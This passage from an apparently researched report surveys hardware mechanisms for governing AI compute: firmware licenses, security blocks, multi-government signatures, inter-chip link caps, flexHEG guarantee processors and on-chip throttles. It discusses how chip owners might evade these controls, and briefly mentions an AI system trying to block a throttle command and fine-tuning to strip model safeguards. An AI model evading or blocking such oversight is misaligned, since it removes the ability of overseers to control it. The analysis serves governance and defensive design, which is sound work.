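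Adding more blocks does not protect against a weakness they all share, such as a broken signature algorithm or a design error that lets the same forged license pass everywhere. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip. One kind would use no cryptography. It would hold 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and each license would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. After five years of roughly monthly licenses, an eavesdropper might have seen half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. That would take around 2^25 attempts, or about a year if the block allows one attempt per second.

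### Firmware or new circuits

The firmware design suits the near term better than the one that needs new circuits. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept of the firmware in three months and a more robust version in six. New circuits can only be added in a new generation of chips, which takes years to design and manufacture and even longer to replace the old one.

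| | Firmware version | Security blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Within a year, by Petrie's estimate | Years, starting with a new chip design |
| Chips already sold | Yes, if they have the security features and the owner installs the update | No |
| Protection against physical attack | A few critical points | Thousands of separate circuits |
| Record of used licenses | Fuses, or a fresh request at each start | None needed |
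| Licenses stored for later restarts | Possible | Not possible |
| Issuer's public key | In the firmware, so the chipmaker can replace it | Fixed in the circuit |

The firmware version covers existing chips only if their holders install the update. Old firmware does not require a license, so already-smuggled chips will keep working without the update. Petrie suggests making the update a legal requirement, or a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives work on a company that expects to buy more chips openly, but they give a smuggler no reason to install the update.

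*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rates firmware licensing as easy to deploy but weak against tampering. Licensing can still be useful because, as Petrie argues, a physical attack that needs expensive equipment and delicate work may succeed on one chip and still be impractical on thousands. A software attack would be more dangerous because owners could copy it easily. If a signed firmware version contains a flaw, a chip remains vulnerable for as long as it accepts that version, even after the chipmaker publishes a corrected one.

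CNAS recommended a gradual approach, starting with firmware licenses as an extra precaution on exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. Chips that show visible damage after tampering would come next, followed eventually by chips that resist tampering well enough to need fewer inspections. Petrie designed his licenses so that a regulator could use the same approval process for firmware and later hardware. Ansari rates both hardware off-switches and on-chip metering as still needing research and development.

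### When several governments must sign

If licenses come from a single issuer, whoever controls its private key can switch off every chip that depends on it. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. The chip would carry all their public keys and count the valid signatures on each license.

Suppose nine governments have one key each. The number of signatures required determines how hard it is to issue a license wrongly and how easy it is to block one:

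| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Governments that must refuse to block a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

Requiring all nine signatures gives each government a veto over chips in all nine countries. It also makes renewal unreliable. If each government independently has a 5 percent chance of failing to sign on time, at least one signature will be missing in 37 percent of renewals. If only six signatures are required, a renewal fails only when four or more governments miss the deadline, which happens about 0.06 percent of the time. A political dispute could make several governments refuse together, which would make failure much more likely.

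In the firmware version, the chipmaker can bypass the license requirement because it signs the firmware with its own key. It could sign a version that accepts licenses from someone else or doesn't check them at all. Even if six governments had to agree on every license, the chipmaker, or the government with power over it, could remove the requirement. Security blocks avoid this because the public keys are part of the circuit, but that also means chips already made could not accept a new member's key.

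Ansari rates multiparty control of training runs as speculative and knows of no prototype. It is still unclear who would choose the signatories, how they would manage the keys, and what the chip should do when one of them does not respond. If the chip kept working without the missing signature, a government that responded late would lose its veto, but if the chip stopped, a government could halt everyone's work by not responding.

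*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) extends the idea beyond governments. In its mathematical model, people affected by an AI agent spend a special currency to support or oppose its continued operation, and the result decides whether the agent's hardware receives another signed license. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its individual contributions. Five supporters who spend 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)^2 = 100, which outweighs the strength of 36 from one opponent who spends 36 units. The model assumes hardware that enforces the license, so it doesn't show that such hardware works. The paper also excludes catastrophic or irreversible harms, for which other authors most want an off-switch.

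### Lost keys, stolen keys and interrupted work

A thief with the issuer's private key can sign unlimited licenses. Petrie suggests keeping keys in specialized secure hardware, requiring several keys for each license, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft does not unlock them all. In the firmware version, the chipmaker can respond to a theft by releasing an update with a new public key, but an owner who has bought licenses signed with the stolen key will not install it, and the old firmware will go on accepting them. In the version that uses security blocks, no owner can change the key.

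If the issuer's keys are destroyed, chips with security blocks stop permanently once their allowances run out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions. Each backup gives thieves another place to look for the keys, so a regulator has to balance the risk of loss against the risk of theft. In the firmware version, the chipmaker could get the chips running again with an update containing a new public key, if the chipmaker still exists and has its own signing key.

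An issuer might also stop issuing licenses. Al Ramiah and colleagues see this as the main attraction, because governments could refuse renewals to pause AI development on chips they had already allowed companies to buy. But an issuer might also stop because of a cyberattack, a budget dispute or a war, and the chip cannot distinguish these from a deliberate pause. Petrie (2024) argues that the chipmaker should not make licensing decisions, because it has a commercial interest in avoiding the bad publicity of a refusal. The chipmaker could still deliver the licenses through its existing servers.

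Even a well-run issuer will sometimes fail to deliver a license on time. If one renewal in 10,000 fails, about three chips in a cluster of 32,000 will stop at each renewal. In a large training run, a few stopped chips can hold up the rest until the operator replaces them or restarts from a saved copy. Storing spare licenses solves most of this problem for the firmware version.

For security blocks, *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as backup if the network fails. This works while the chips stay on. If a storm cuts both the power and the network, every allowance returns to zero and every block generates a new nonce, so the operator cannot restart any chip until the issuer has received the new nonces and sent back licenses.

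## Designs that cap the links between chips

A cap on the links between chips needs no license issuer, because a chip can apply it using only its own measurements. A chip can apply a speed cap the same way, but a speed cap restricts all work equally, while a link cap mainly restricts work spread across many chips, such as large training runs.

### Why large training runs need fast links

Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once, each on a different part of the training data. At every step, each copy calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight. The copies then average their gradients so they all make the same change and stay identical. Since a gradient has one number for every weight, this exchange involves a huge amount of data. Copies of a finished model have nothing to average, so each can process user requests without exchanging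 data with the others.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much more data chips must exchange to train DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, than to answer requests with it. In 16-bit form, the model's gradients take up 1.342 terabytes. If a training step takes ten seconds, each copy of the model has to send and receive a total of about 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs answering text requests with the same model needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, almost 200,000 times less. They call these estimates imprecise, but the gap would still be very large if the estimates were wrong by a factor of 100.

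Large models need fast links even for inference, because developers spread the weights of a single copy over dozens or hundreds of chips. Slowing every link, as Nvidia did moderately in its A800 and H800 chips, therefore affects inference too. The alternative is to keep links fast within a group of chips and cap the traffic that leaves the group.

### The fixed set

The US Commerce Department described such a design in its October 2023 request for comment. Its example is a product containing up to 256 accelerators, along with CPUs and network cards. These parts exchange data with each other at high speed, but the product's communication with the outside is capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Capping one direction is enough, because each group of chips must both send and receive data to average gradients. Small and medium-scale training would still be possible. The department asked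 for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for comments on their cost, timeline and market demand.

The department later extended the comment deadline to January 17, 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CNAS published its on-chip governance report nine days before the deadline. It took the request as a sign of official interest and advised chipmakers to start early. RAND's paper from the same month named the design the fixed set. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit RAND with introducing the mechanism, but the Commerce Department had described it about three months earlier.

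The chips in a pod need a way to recognize each other. In the department's example, each device holds a private key in a tamperproof circuit and uses it to sign messages to the others. Before opening a fast link, a chip could have its neighbor sign a nonce, then look the neighbor up in a list of pod members. Any device that failed this check would get only the slow rate.

An owner might defeat a one-time identity check by letting an approved chip answer it and then diverting the data to a different chip. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting all the traffic that leaves a chip and giving the decryption keys only to approved chips. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic, but it would probably need more of them for NVLink. Repeating the identity check at random times would require less new hardware but be less secure.

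A chip could also bypass its capped links by sending gradients over PCIe to the server's CPU, which could pass them on to another pod. The Commerce Department's example includes the CPUs and network cards in the capped product, so something at the product's outer edge, probably the network cards, would have to enforce the limit. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could then carry averaged gradients between pods. A cluster of 32,000 chips has 125 pods of 256. If one compromised network card per pod were enough, an attacker would have to defeat 125 devices, compared with 32,000 under a scheme that locks every chip separately.

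### How the pod is fixed and repaired

The manufacturer could fix the pod's membership physically by building the chips into one sealed product with no other fast connectors. It could also burn a fingerprint of the membership list into each chip's fuses, or store a signed list in memory that it can update later. O'Gara and colleagues describe a looser alternative, an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can communicate with. A regulator could raise or lower the cap by sending a signed message, which makes the rule more flexible but means the chip depends on a key holder again.

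Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues list replacing them securely as an open problem. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, a pod of 256 would lose about 13 in the first year and 37 within three years. If fuses permanently set which chips belong to the pod, the owner cannot add a replacement, so the manufacturer would have to include spare chips or exchange the whole pod.

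With a signed list, the manufacturer could sign a new version that names the replacement for a failed chip. The remaining chips would then have to reject the old version. Otherwise, they could connect removed chips to new ones, and the owner could enlarge the pod by repeatedly reporting false failures. The manufacturer might also want the failed chip back before signing. It would learn about the owner's repairs, but not about the work the chips do.

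### How much a cap slows training

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each pod trains one copy. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 200 GB. A common way to average them is to pass data around a ring of pods in two rounds. In the first round, the pods add up their gradients piece by piece until each pod has the average for one share of the parameters. In the second, they pass these averages along until every pod has all of them. With many pods, each pod sends almost 200 GB per round, or about 400 GB per training step.

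The time this takes depends on what the 1 GB/s limit applies to. The Commerce Department's wording applies it to the whole product. Ansari summarizes the proposal as a limit on communication between chips outside the pod, which could mean 1 GB/s per chip, or 256 GB/s in total for a pod of 256 chips.

The table compares the two readings for a training run that would take 90 days without a cap. Each step is assumed to take one second of calculation, followed by the exchange. One second is about right for 32,000 chips at the speeds used earlier, if each step covers 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

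| Cap | Chips per pod | Time for each exchange | Length of the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s per chip | 64 | 6.25 seconds | 1.8 years |
| 1 GB/s per chip | 256 | 1.6 seconds | 230 days |
| 1 GB/s per pod | 64 or 256 | 400 seconds | 99 years |

Under a per-chip cap, pod size matters as much as the cap itself. Going from 64 to 256 chips speeds up the exchange as much as raising the limit to 4 GB/s would. If a regulator set only the rate per chip, whoever chose the pod size would control how strict the rule was. Under a cap on the whole pod, pod size does not affect the exchange time, but it still determines how much training fits inside the pod.

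A developer can reduce the delay by exchanging data during the calculation, or by calculating for longer between exchanges. Each step would have to cover about 8 billion tokens to last as long as a 400-second exchange. The copies would then average their gradients fewer than 20,000 times in 90 days, compared with almost 8 million times without the cap. Ordinary training uses such large steps inefficiently, a problem that low-communication training methods are meant to overcome.

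### Lawful work that a cap slows

Some scientific simulations also exchange data constantly. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere among many chips, and chips working on neighboring regions must exchange the values along their shared edges at every time step. If each pod had 1 GB of edge data to send per step, a cap of 1 GB/s per pod would add a second to each step, or about 28 hours over 100,000 steps. The cap applies regardless of the data's content, so it cannot exempt weather forecasts.

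Companies that serve very large models need pods with enough memory to hold them. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which is too little for DeepSeek-R1 even at one byte per parameter. Seventy-two of Nvidia's newer GB200 GPUs have 13.5 terabytes, according to *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design brief from Lucid Computing, which is developing this kind of limit. That much memory is enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters. A model too large for one pod would have to send intermediate results across the slow links for every token. Bigger pods would solve this but would also allow more training inside each one.

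Loading a model into a pod also takes time. Six terabytes would take 100 minutes at 1 GB/s. An appendix to Lucid Computing's brief, generated by an AI model, recommends a cap of 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) for each 72-GPU pod, at which loading would take more than 13 hours. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, loading a model exceeded the limit of 1 MB/s, a rate at which six terabytes would take 69 days. A pod could store its own copy of the model, but each new version would take just as long to load. The delay also helps protect the model, because a thief would need just as long to copy it out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already uses bandwidth limits to protect its models' weights.

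Once the model is loaded, a tight cap may hardly affect inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin generated text, images and video on two machines with two GPUs each, and traffic between the machines stayed below 1 MB/s for all three. Image generation came closest, peaking at about 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds. A busier machine could easily exceed the limit, and they recommend adjusting it to the request rate and the type of output.

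Lucid Computing's design would restrict customers further. A router would send each request to a random pod, so a pod could not easily pass training data to a chosen partner. Pods could not browse the web or run code for an AI agent, so software outside the pod would have to do this and return the results as a new request. Lucid Computing expects little disruption to ordinary text generation, but considerable disruption to fine-tuning, interactive debugging and services that keep a user's session on one machine.

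### Harmful work that fits in one pod

A link cap does not prevent harmful work that fits in a single pod. At the speed assumed earlier, 256 chips perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 90 days. They would need about three years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 31 years to reach California's 10^26. But they could add 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning to an existing model in less than four months, and fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards can take far less compute.

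Someone could also use the pod to run a finished model for cyberattacks or mass surveillance. With 125 pods, they could run at least 125 copies, since the copies don't need to exchange gradients. The Commerce Department's example limits the number of chips in a pod but not their speed, so a pod could do more with each new generation of chips.

### How ready the design is

In April 2026 Ansari rated link limits built into chips as "speculative", the lowest of his four ratings, for ideas with no clear path to implementation. The H100's NVLink already provides fast links within a pod, but no chip caps its traffic with chips outside the pod. He rated cluster-size limits imposed by equipment outside the chip as near-term. Even so, link limits are common in the proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*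 lists fixed sets of chips as a way to enforce export restrictions.

Ansari also found no published quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate scientific computing. O'Gara and colleagues had left both the pod size and the cap open. In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggested a default of 1 to 10 megabits per second between machines, and found 1 MB/s sufficient as a hard limit on their cluster. But they tested only AI workloads, on four GPUs, so their results provide little evidence about scientific computing.

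The proposed limits are easier to compare per chip. The Commerce Department's 1 GB/s, spread over 256 chips, comes to about 3.9 MB/s each, compared with 1.7 MB/s for Lucid Computing's limit and 0.5 MB/s for Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hard limit. Allowing each chip 1 GB/s would permit 256 times as much bandwidth as the Commerce Department's wording, and far more training.

The recent prototypes and designs put the controls outside the accelerator. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software measures network traffic and sends the results to a verifier, which is usage reporting, although they also discuss a hard limit. They mention another 2026 prototype, by Amodo, that limits bandwidth with separate network processors. Lucid Computing would put its limiter in network equipment at the edge of each pod and protect it with cameras and spot inspections, but has not yet built the system or tested it against attackers.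 A self-enforcing fixed set would have to keep its cap in place without inspectors, even when the owner has full physical access to the hardware, and none of these projects has tested whether one can.

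## Designs that add a processor to check the rules

A link cap restricts weather forecasting as well as AI training. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would make enforcement more selective. Each accelerator would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small separate computer that checks the accelerator's instructions and data against a set of rules and blocks any operation that would break one.

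David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, developed the original concept. A short August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set two conditions for the design. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and rule-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Changeable rules require a general-purpose processor, because fixed circuits such as Petrie's security blocks can only check licenses.

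### What the guarantee processor sees and controls

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list 25 requirements for a full system. About half concern practical matters such as cost, cooling and how soon the hardware could be ready. Four others are central to enforcing a rule inside the chip:

1. The guarantee processor needs access to the accelerator's data and instructions, so that it can work out what the chip is doing.
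2. It needs an accurate clock to enforce rules that depend on the date.
3. It needs enough control over the accelerator to stop a forbidden operation without damaging the hardware.
4. It needs confidential, authenticated links to the guarantee processors in other enclosures, so that they can rely on each other's records.

Petrie and Aarne propose putting the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, an arrangement they call an interlock. The guarantee processor then sees all the work the owner gives the accelerator and can block an operation by not passing it on. It also relies less on the accelerator's own counters, which the owner of an H100 can forge.

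The closer the interlock is to the chip's arithmetic circuits, the more data it has to keep up with. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, the most promising place for outside engineers to start. A data center can replace it without changing the accelerator, and Amazon already uses its own controllers to separate customers from one another. But the controller has no direct access to what chips exchange over NVLink. It could read the accelerator's memory instead, although a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

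The guarantee processor also has to make sense of what it sees. In the method that Petrie and Aarne recommend for ambitious research, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, for example the multiplication of two blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample and compares the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be about as fast as one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. At that speed it could recheck roughly one operation in 192. A developer who misdeclared a single operation would probably get away with it, but the chance of misdeclaring 1,000 without detection would be

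(191/192)^1000 ≈ 0.5 percent.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that these declarations would amount to 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, so a cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte every second, far too much for each guarantee processor to keep its own copy. To check a rule that depends on the full history of a run, such as a ban on reinforcement learning, the processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves, which Petrie and Aarne say needs significant research. A cap on total compute is much easier to check, because the processors only have to keep one number for each chip.

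### A compute cap across three chips

In the flexHEG design, chips can jointly enforce a limit on a model's total training compute, because every result that leaves an accelerator carries a signed record of the computation that went into it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls these records "receipts".

Before a run starts, each accelerator switches off and on again to clear leftover data. Its guarantee processor then creates a new identity number, sets its operation count to zero, and starts a log with a separate count for every chip whose work has contributed to its data. When a result arrives from another chip, the guarantee processor compares its log with that chip's log and keeps the higher count for each chip. This is safe because a chip's count only rises, so the higher count includes the lower one.

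Suppose chips A, B and C work on one model under a cap of 10 units, where a unit is some large number of operations. Each row of the table shows the log of the chip named first. The last column shows what would happen if each chip kept only one total and added every incoming total to it.

| Event | A's count | B's count | C's count | Total | Total by simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does 4 units of work | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
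| B, after doing 2 units, receives A's result | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A does 1 more unit, then receives B's result | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| C, after doing 1 unit, receives A's new result | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

Simple addition double-counts work in the third row. B's total of 6 includes the 4 units that A did earlier, and A adds them again when the result comes back. The chips would stop a run that had used only 7 of its 10 units. With separate counts, A identifies its own earlier work in B's log and doesn't add it again.

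C can now do 2 more units, which brings its total to 10, and its guarantee processor then blocks any further work on the model. Meanwhile B does 3 more units. B's log shows 4 for A and 5 for B, a total of 9, so B may continue. But if B sends its result to C, the combined log would be 5 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, a total of 13, so C's guarantee processor blocks its accelerator from combining the two results. The owner sees the operation fail, and nobody outside the cluster receives any message.

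In a real training run, the copies of the model average their gradients at every step, so each chip's log soon covers the whole cluster. Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for a chip's identity number and 12 for its count. The log would take up about 0.9 megabytes for 32,000 chips and about 28 megabytes for a million, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

The guarantee processors must also verify that they are communicating with each other and not with an imitation built by the owner. Each processor could look up its partners' public keys in a local table, normally supplied by the manufacturer, and use them to set up encrypted links. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which the processor requests the keys and permission to connect from an outside authority. The authority would then learn how the owner has put the cluster together, so whether the cap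 works without reporting depends partly on which version the firmware uses.

### Work that the count misses

The count is reliable only if the chips can trace where their data came from. A developer could stop training at the cap, copy out the partly trained model without its log, and load it again as if it were ordinary training data that took no computation to produce. An auditor could prevent this by inspecting outside data and signing its hash, but the developer would then have to show the data to an outsider. Alternatively, the guarantee processors could accept large amounts of data only if its hash had appeared in a public record, such as a blockchain, some months earlier.

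Enforcing the delay requires disclosing almost nothing, and it is effective against repeated restarts. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month wait, a developer who wanted 10^27 FLOP would need ten runs, and the waits between them would add up to more than two years. But an honest developer would also have to wait three months to train on new data. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of new data in without delay and keep a running total, which would probably be enough for users typing questions.

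The count misses some work. If a chip generates thousands of practice solutions for a model to learn from and sends on only the good ones, the work it did on the others after its last message does not appear in any other chip's log. A developer could also train several models, each below the cap, and combine them into one larger system, and the guarantee processors would register only separate runs. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest that developers could report basic facts about their training runs so that a regulator can look for suspicious patterns. That would bring back some of the reporting the design was meant to avoid.

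A developer may also be able to copy finished weights from the protected chips to ordinary accelerators and continue training them there. Petrie and colleagues think this is unlikely to help the developer more than a tenfold increase in compute would, and recommend setting the cap low enough to allow for it. The hardware could instead encrypt the weights so that only other protected chips can read them, but the model's owner could then use it only on approved hardware.

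### Protecting the check from the chip's owner

Physical security is the hardest requirement to meet, because the owner has the device in its own building and may have years to tamper with it. If the owner can separate the accelerator from its guarantee processor, the checks no longer restrict what the accelerator does.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector afterwards that someone has opened it. This is enough if inspectors visit regularly and a violation in the meantime would not be disastrous. A chip that enforces rules without inspectors needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects an intrusion and reacts immediately. One possible sensor is a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls. Damaging the mesh changes its electrical properties. A battery would keep the sensors working during shipping and power cuts.

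The device reacts first by erasing its secret keys, so the owner can't use them to sign false receipts or decrypt stored data. It also permanently disables the accelerator, which could otherwise still do arithmetic. An owner who had openly abandoned the rules could then run a cluster of such chips without any guarantee processors. To make a chip that can be disabled this way, a chipmaker could spread millions of one-time memory elements through it and design it to stop working once they change state. For existing chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest using a stored electrical charge to destroy critical circuits.

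Permanent disabling makes false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 wrongly detected tampering each year, a cluster of 32,000 chips would lose 32 good accelerators. Disabling would also be dangerous if someone could trigger it remotely, so Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor, with no remote trigger.

The enclosure also has to let out a lot of heat. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues considers a chip that gives off 700 watts through a copper wall 2 centimeters thick. The chip would be about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the wall, which is tolerable. Newer accelerators produce up to 1,200 watts, which would raise the difference to 73 °C over the same area, although newer chips are also larger. Air or liquid could carry the heat out through openings, but an attacker might use them too.

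Repairs are another problem. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware. If each enclosure holds one accelerator, a technician can swap the whole unit. An enclosure around a server or rack would be quicker to design, but it would need spare chips inside, because opening it for repairs would give an attacker an opportunity.

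Engineers have used tamper-responsive enclosures for decades to protect small devices that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne report that only four devices on sale in April 2025 had the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Researchers have published attacks that defeated the hardware protection on shipped products. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device.

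These doubts changed the proposal. The 2024 memo presented local checking as a way to avoid chip registries and human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that a fully automatic system was probably infeasible, at least at first. They now think early versions will need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. Owners would therefore no longer be anonymous, though the chips still would not have to report their workloads to anyone. Petrie and colleagues also discuss versions that only verify claims and block nothing.

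### Time, cost and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. Their own estimates make this look difficult. They estimate that adding the hardware to every leading accelerator design would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make older ones uncompetitive for frontier training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chipmaker starts work.

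Adding the guarantee processor to existing servers would be faster. Petrie and Aarne think an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fit easily into current systems. Their plan uses a tamper-evident enclosure rather than a tamper-responsive one, so it would not meet the memo's condition that nobody can bypass the check and still have a working accelerator.

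The effect on performance is also uncertain. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt its traffic:

| Traffic encrypted | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|
| PCIe | about 0.5 percent |
| NVLink | about 3 percent |
| Memory | about 11 percent |

These figures come from counting operations, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent, or 5 percent if regulations required it. Encrypting NVLink alone might account for most of that increase. The guarantee processors could do less work by authenticating only a random sample of the traffic, but the data would no longer be confidential and the security would be harder to analyze. The accelerator could also slow down if it had to wait for the guarantee processor to check each operation,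 and Petrie and Aarne give no measurements of this delay.

The memo expressed hope of demonstrating convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. By the time of the interim report in August 2024, a proof of concept was being built from off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. It was not intended to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail from outside, which makes it more like Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe than an interlock. They report no test in which an interlock blocked work on a real accelerator.

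Private funders have supported further development. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* was a funding round for research to show that the design is feasible and make it more mature. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered a total of $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of work, including prototypes of location checks and secure bandwidth limiters. The $10 million maximum only reaches the bottom of the range that Petrie and Aarne gave for a full flexHEG project.

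## Simulations and training experiments with restricted hardware

The evidence on how restrictions affect AI work is better than the evidence on whether a chip can keep them in place. Engineers can simulate a chip with a smaller cache before anyone builds one, and they can train models over slow links using ordinary hardware. The simulations were designed with control of AI in mind. The training experiments were run for other reasons, mostly to combine chips in different places, but their results also show how a cap on links would affect training.

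### Slowing a chip from inside

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU and tested ways to slow it during a job. The Princeton researchers wanted an option between letting a dangerous AI system run at full speed and shutting the chip down, which would also stop any harmless work on it.

The researchers used AccelSim, a program that models a GPU one clock cycle at a time, to run matrix multiplications and attention calculations with the dimensions of three language models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They varied ten settings of the chip's memory system, cutting sizes and speeds in steps to one eighth of normal and lengthening delays to eight times normal. They left the arithmetic circuits alone because changing them would take more redesign and slow other programs more.

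Four restrictions worked best. Three affect the L2 cache, a fast store shared by all the chip's cores that holds data from the larger, slower main memory. The fourth affects the small "shared memory" inside each core. The table shows how much each restriction, at its strictest setting, slows prefill (reading the prompt) and decoding (writing the answer). An 80 percent loss of speed means the work takes five times as long.

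| Restriction | Prefill | Decoding | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to one eighth | 80 percent | 3 percent | 5,120 |
| L2 cache delay times eight | 3 percent | 80 percent | 10,680 |
| L2 cache output rate cut to one eighth | 66 percent | 19 percent | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access cut to one eighth | 63 percent | 17 percent | None |

Ma and Forzani estimate that each throttle needs fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), although two of their own totals are slightly higher. At a few dozen transistors per flip-flop, a throttle would need fewer than a million transistors, compared with 400 million for Petrie's 10,000 security blocks. However, most of Petrie's transistors are for checking signatures, which the throttles do not do.

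### Why reading and writing slow down differently

In the simulated prefill, the chip multiplies each weight by data from 4,096 tokens at once. In decoding, it handles one new token for each of 128 requests, so it does 1/32 as much arithmetic with each weight it fetches.

A slower cache hardly affects prefill, because the chip has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits for data. During decoding, the chip soon runs out of other work and sits idle until the data arrives.

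A smaller cache slows prefill more than decoding. In prefill, many cores use the same data repeatedly, and if the cache can no longer hold it, they have to fetch it again from main memory. Decoding reuses so little data that an eighth of the cache is nearly enough.

Neither restriction would therefore slow all inference. Ma and Forzani varied the number of tokens processed together and found that the delay was more effective for small numbers, while the other three restrictions were more effective for large ones, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024. A chip that cannot detect which kind of work it is doing would need both. If the effects of two restrictions were independent, two that each halve the speed would together reduce it to a quarter. Most pairs slowed the chip less than independent effects would, because it was already waiting at one bottleneck when it reached the other. A few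 pairs slowed it more, such as a smaller cache combined with slower main memory during prefill.

The throttles switch in a single cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. It settled within about 5,000 cycles after a cut to shared-memory access, but took up to about 80,000 after a cut to cache size, because data already in the closed part of the cache stays usable until other data replaces it. At the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds, but Ma and Forzani give 50 milliseconds, which would be about 70 million cycles. Either delay is short enough for any AI compute rule.

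They also ran six non-AI programs, covering scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The memory restrictions slowed these far less than they slowed the language models, while switching off cores slowed almost everything. The exception was a physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. The memory restrictions are therefore more selective than a link cap. But these were Nvidia's sample programs at their default settings, and a full-sized scientific simulation might depend on the cache much more.

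### The missing trigger

Ma and Forzani deliberately leave open what should trigger the throttle, but they mention two possibilities. A classifier on the chip could recognize dangerous behavior, which they say depends on progress in understanding how AI models work internally. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send the chip a signed command, which the owner or the AI system might try to block.

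A throttle makes false alarms from an on-chip classifier less harmful, because they would only delay a customer's work, not destroy it. The circuits could also supply the "throttling action" in RAND's license design, which takes effect without any command. The penalty would be much milder than in RAND's example, though, because the strictest cuts in the table leave about 20 percent of normal performance, while RAND's leaves 1 percent.

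The study also covers only inference. Training includes large matrix multiplications similar to those in prefill, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too, but Ma and Forzani did not simulate a backward pass or an optimizer update. If training speed fell by the same 80 percent, a 90-day run would take 450 days, or would need five times as many chips to finish in 90 days.

Even the inference results call for some caution, because the estimates for whole models add up separately simulated calculations and the A100 is several generations old. Ma and Forzani expect the pattern to hold on newer chips but say the exact losses may change. They also assume that nobody can alter the circuits and argue, without testing it, that rewritten software could recover little of the lost speed. A test on real silicon would require a chipmaker to build the throttles.

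### Training with fewer exchanges

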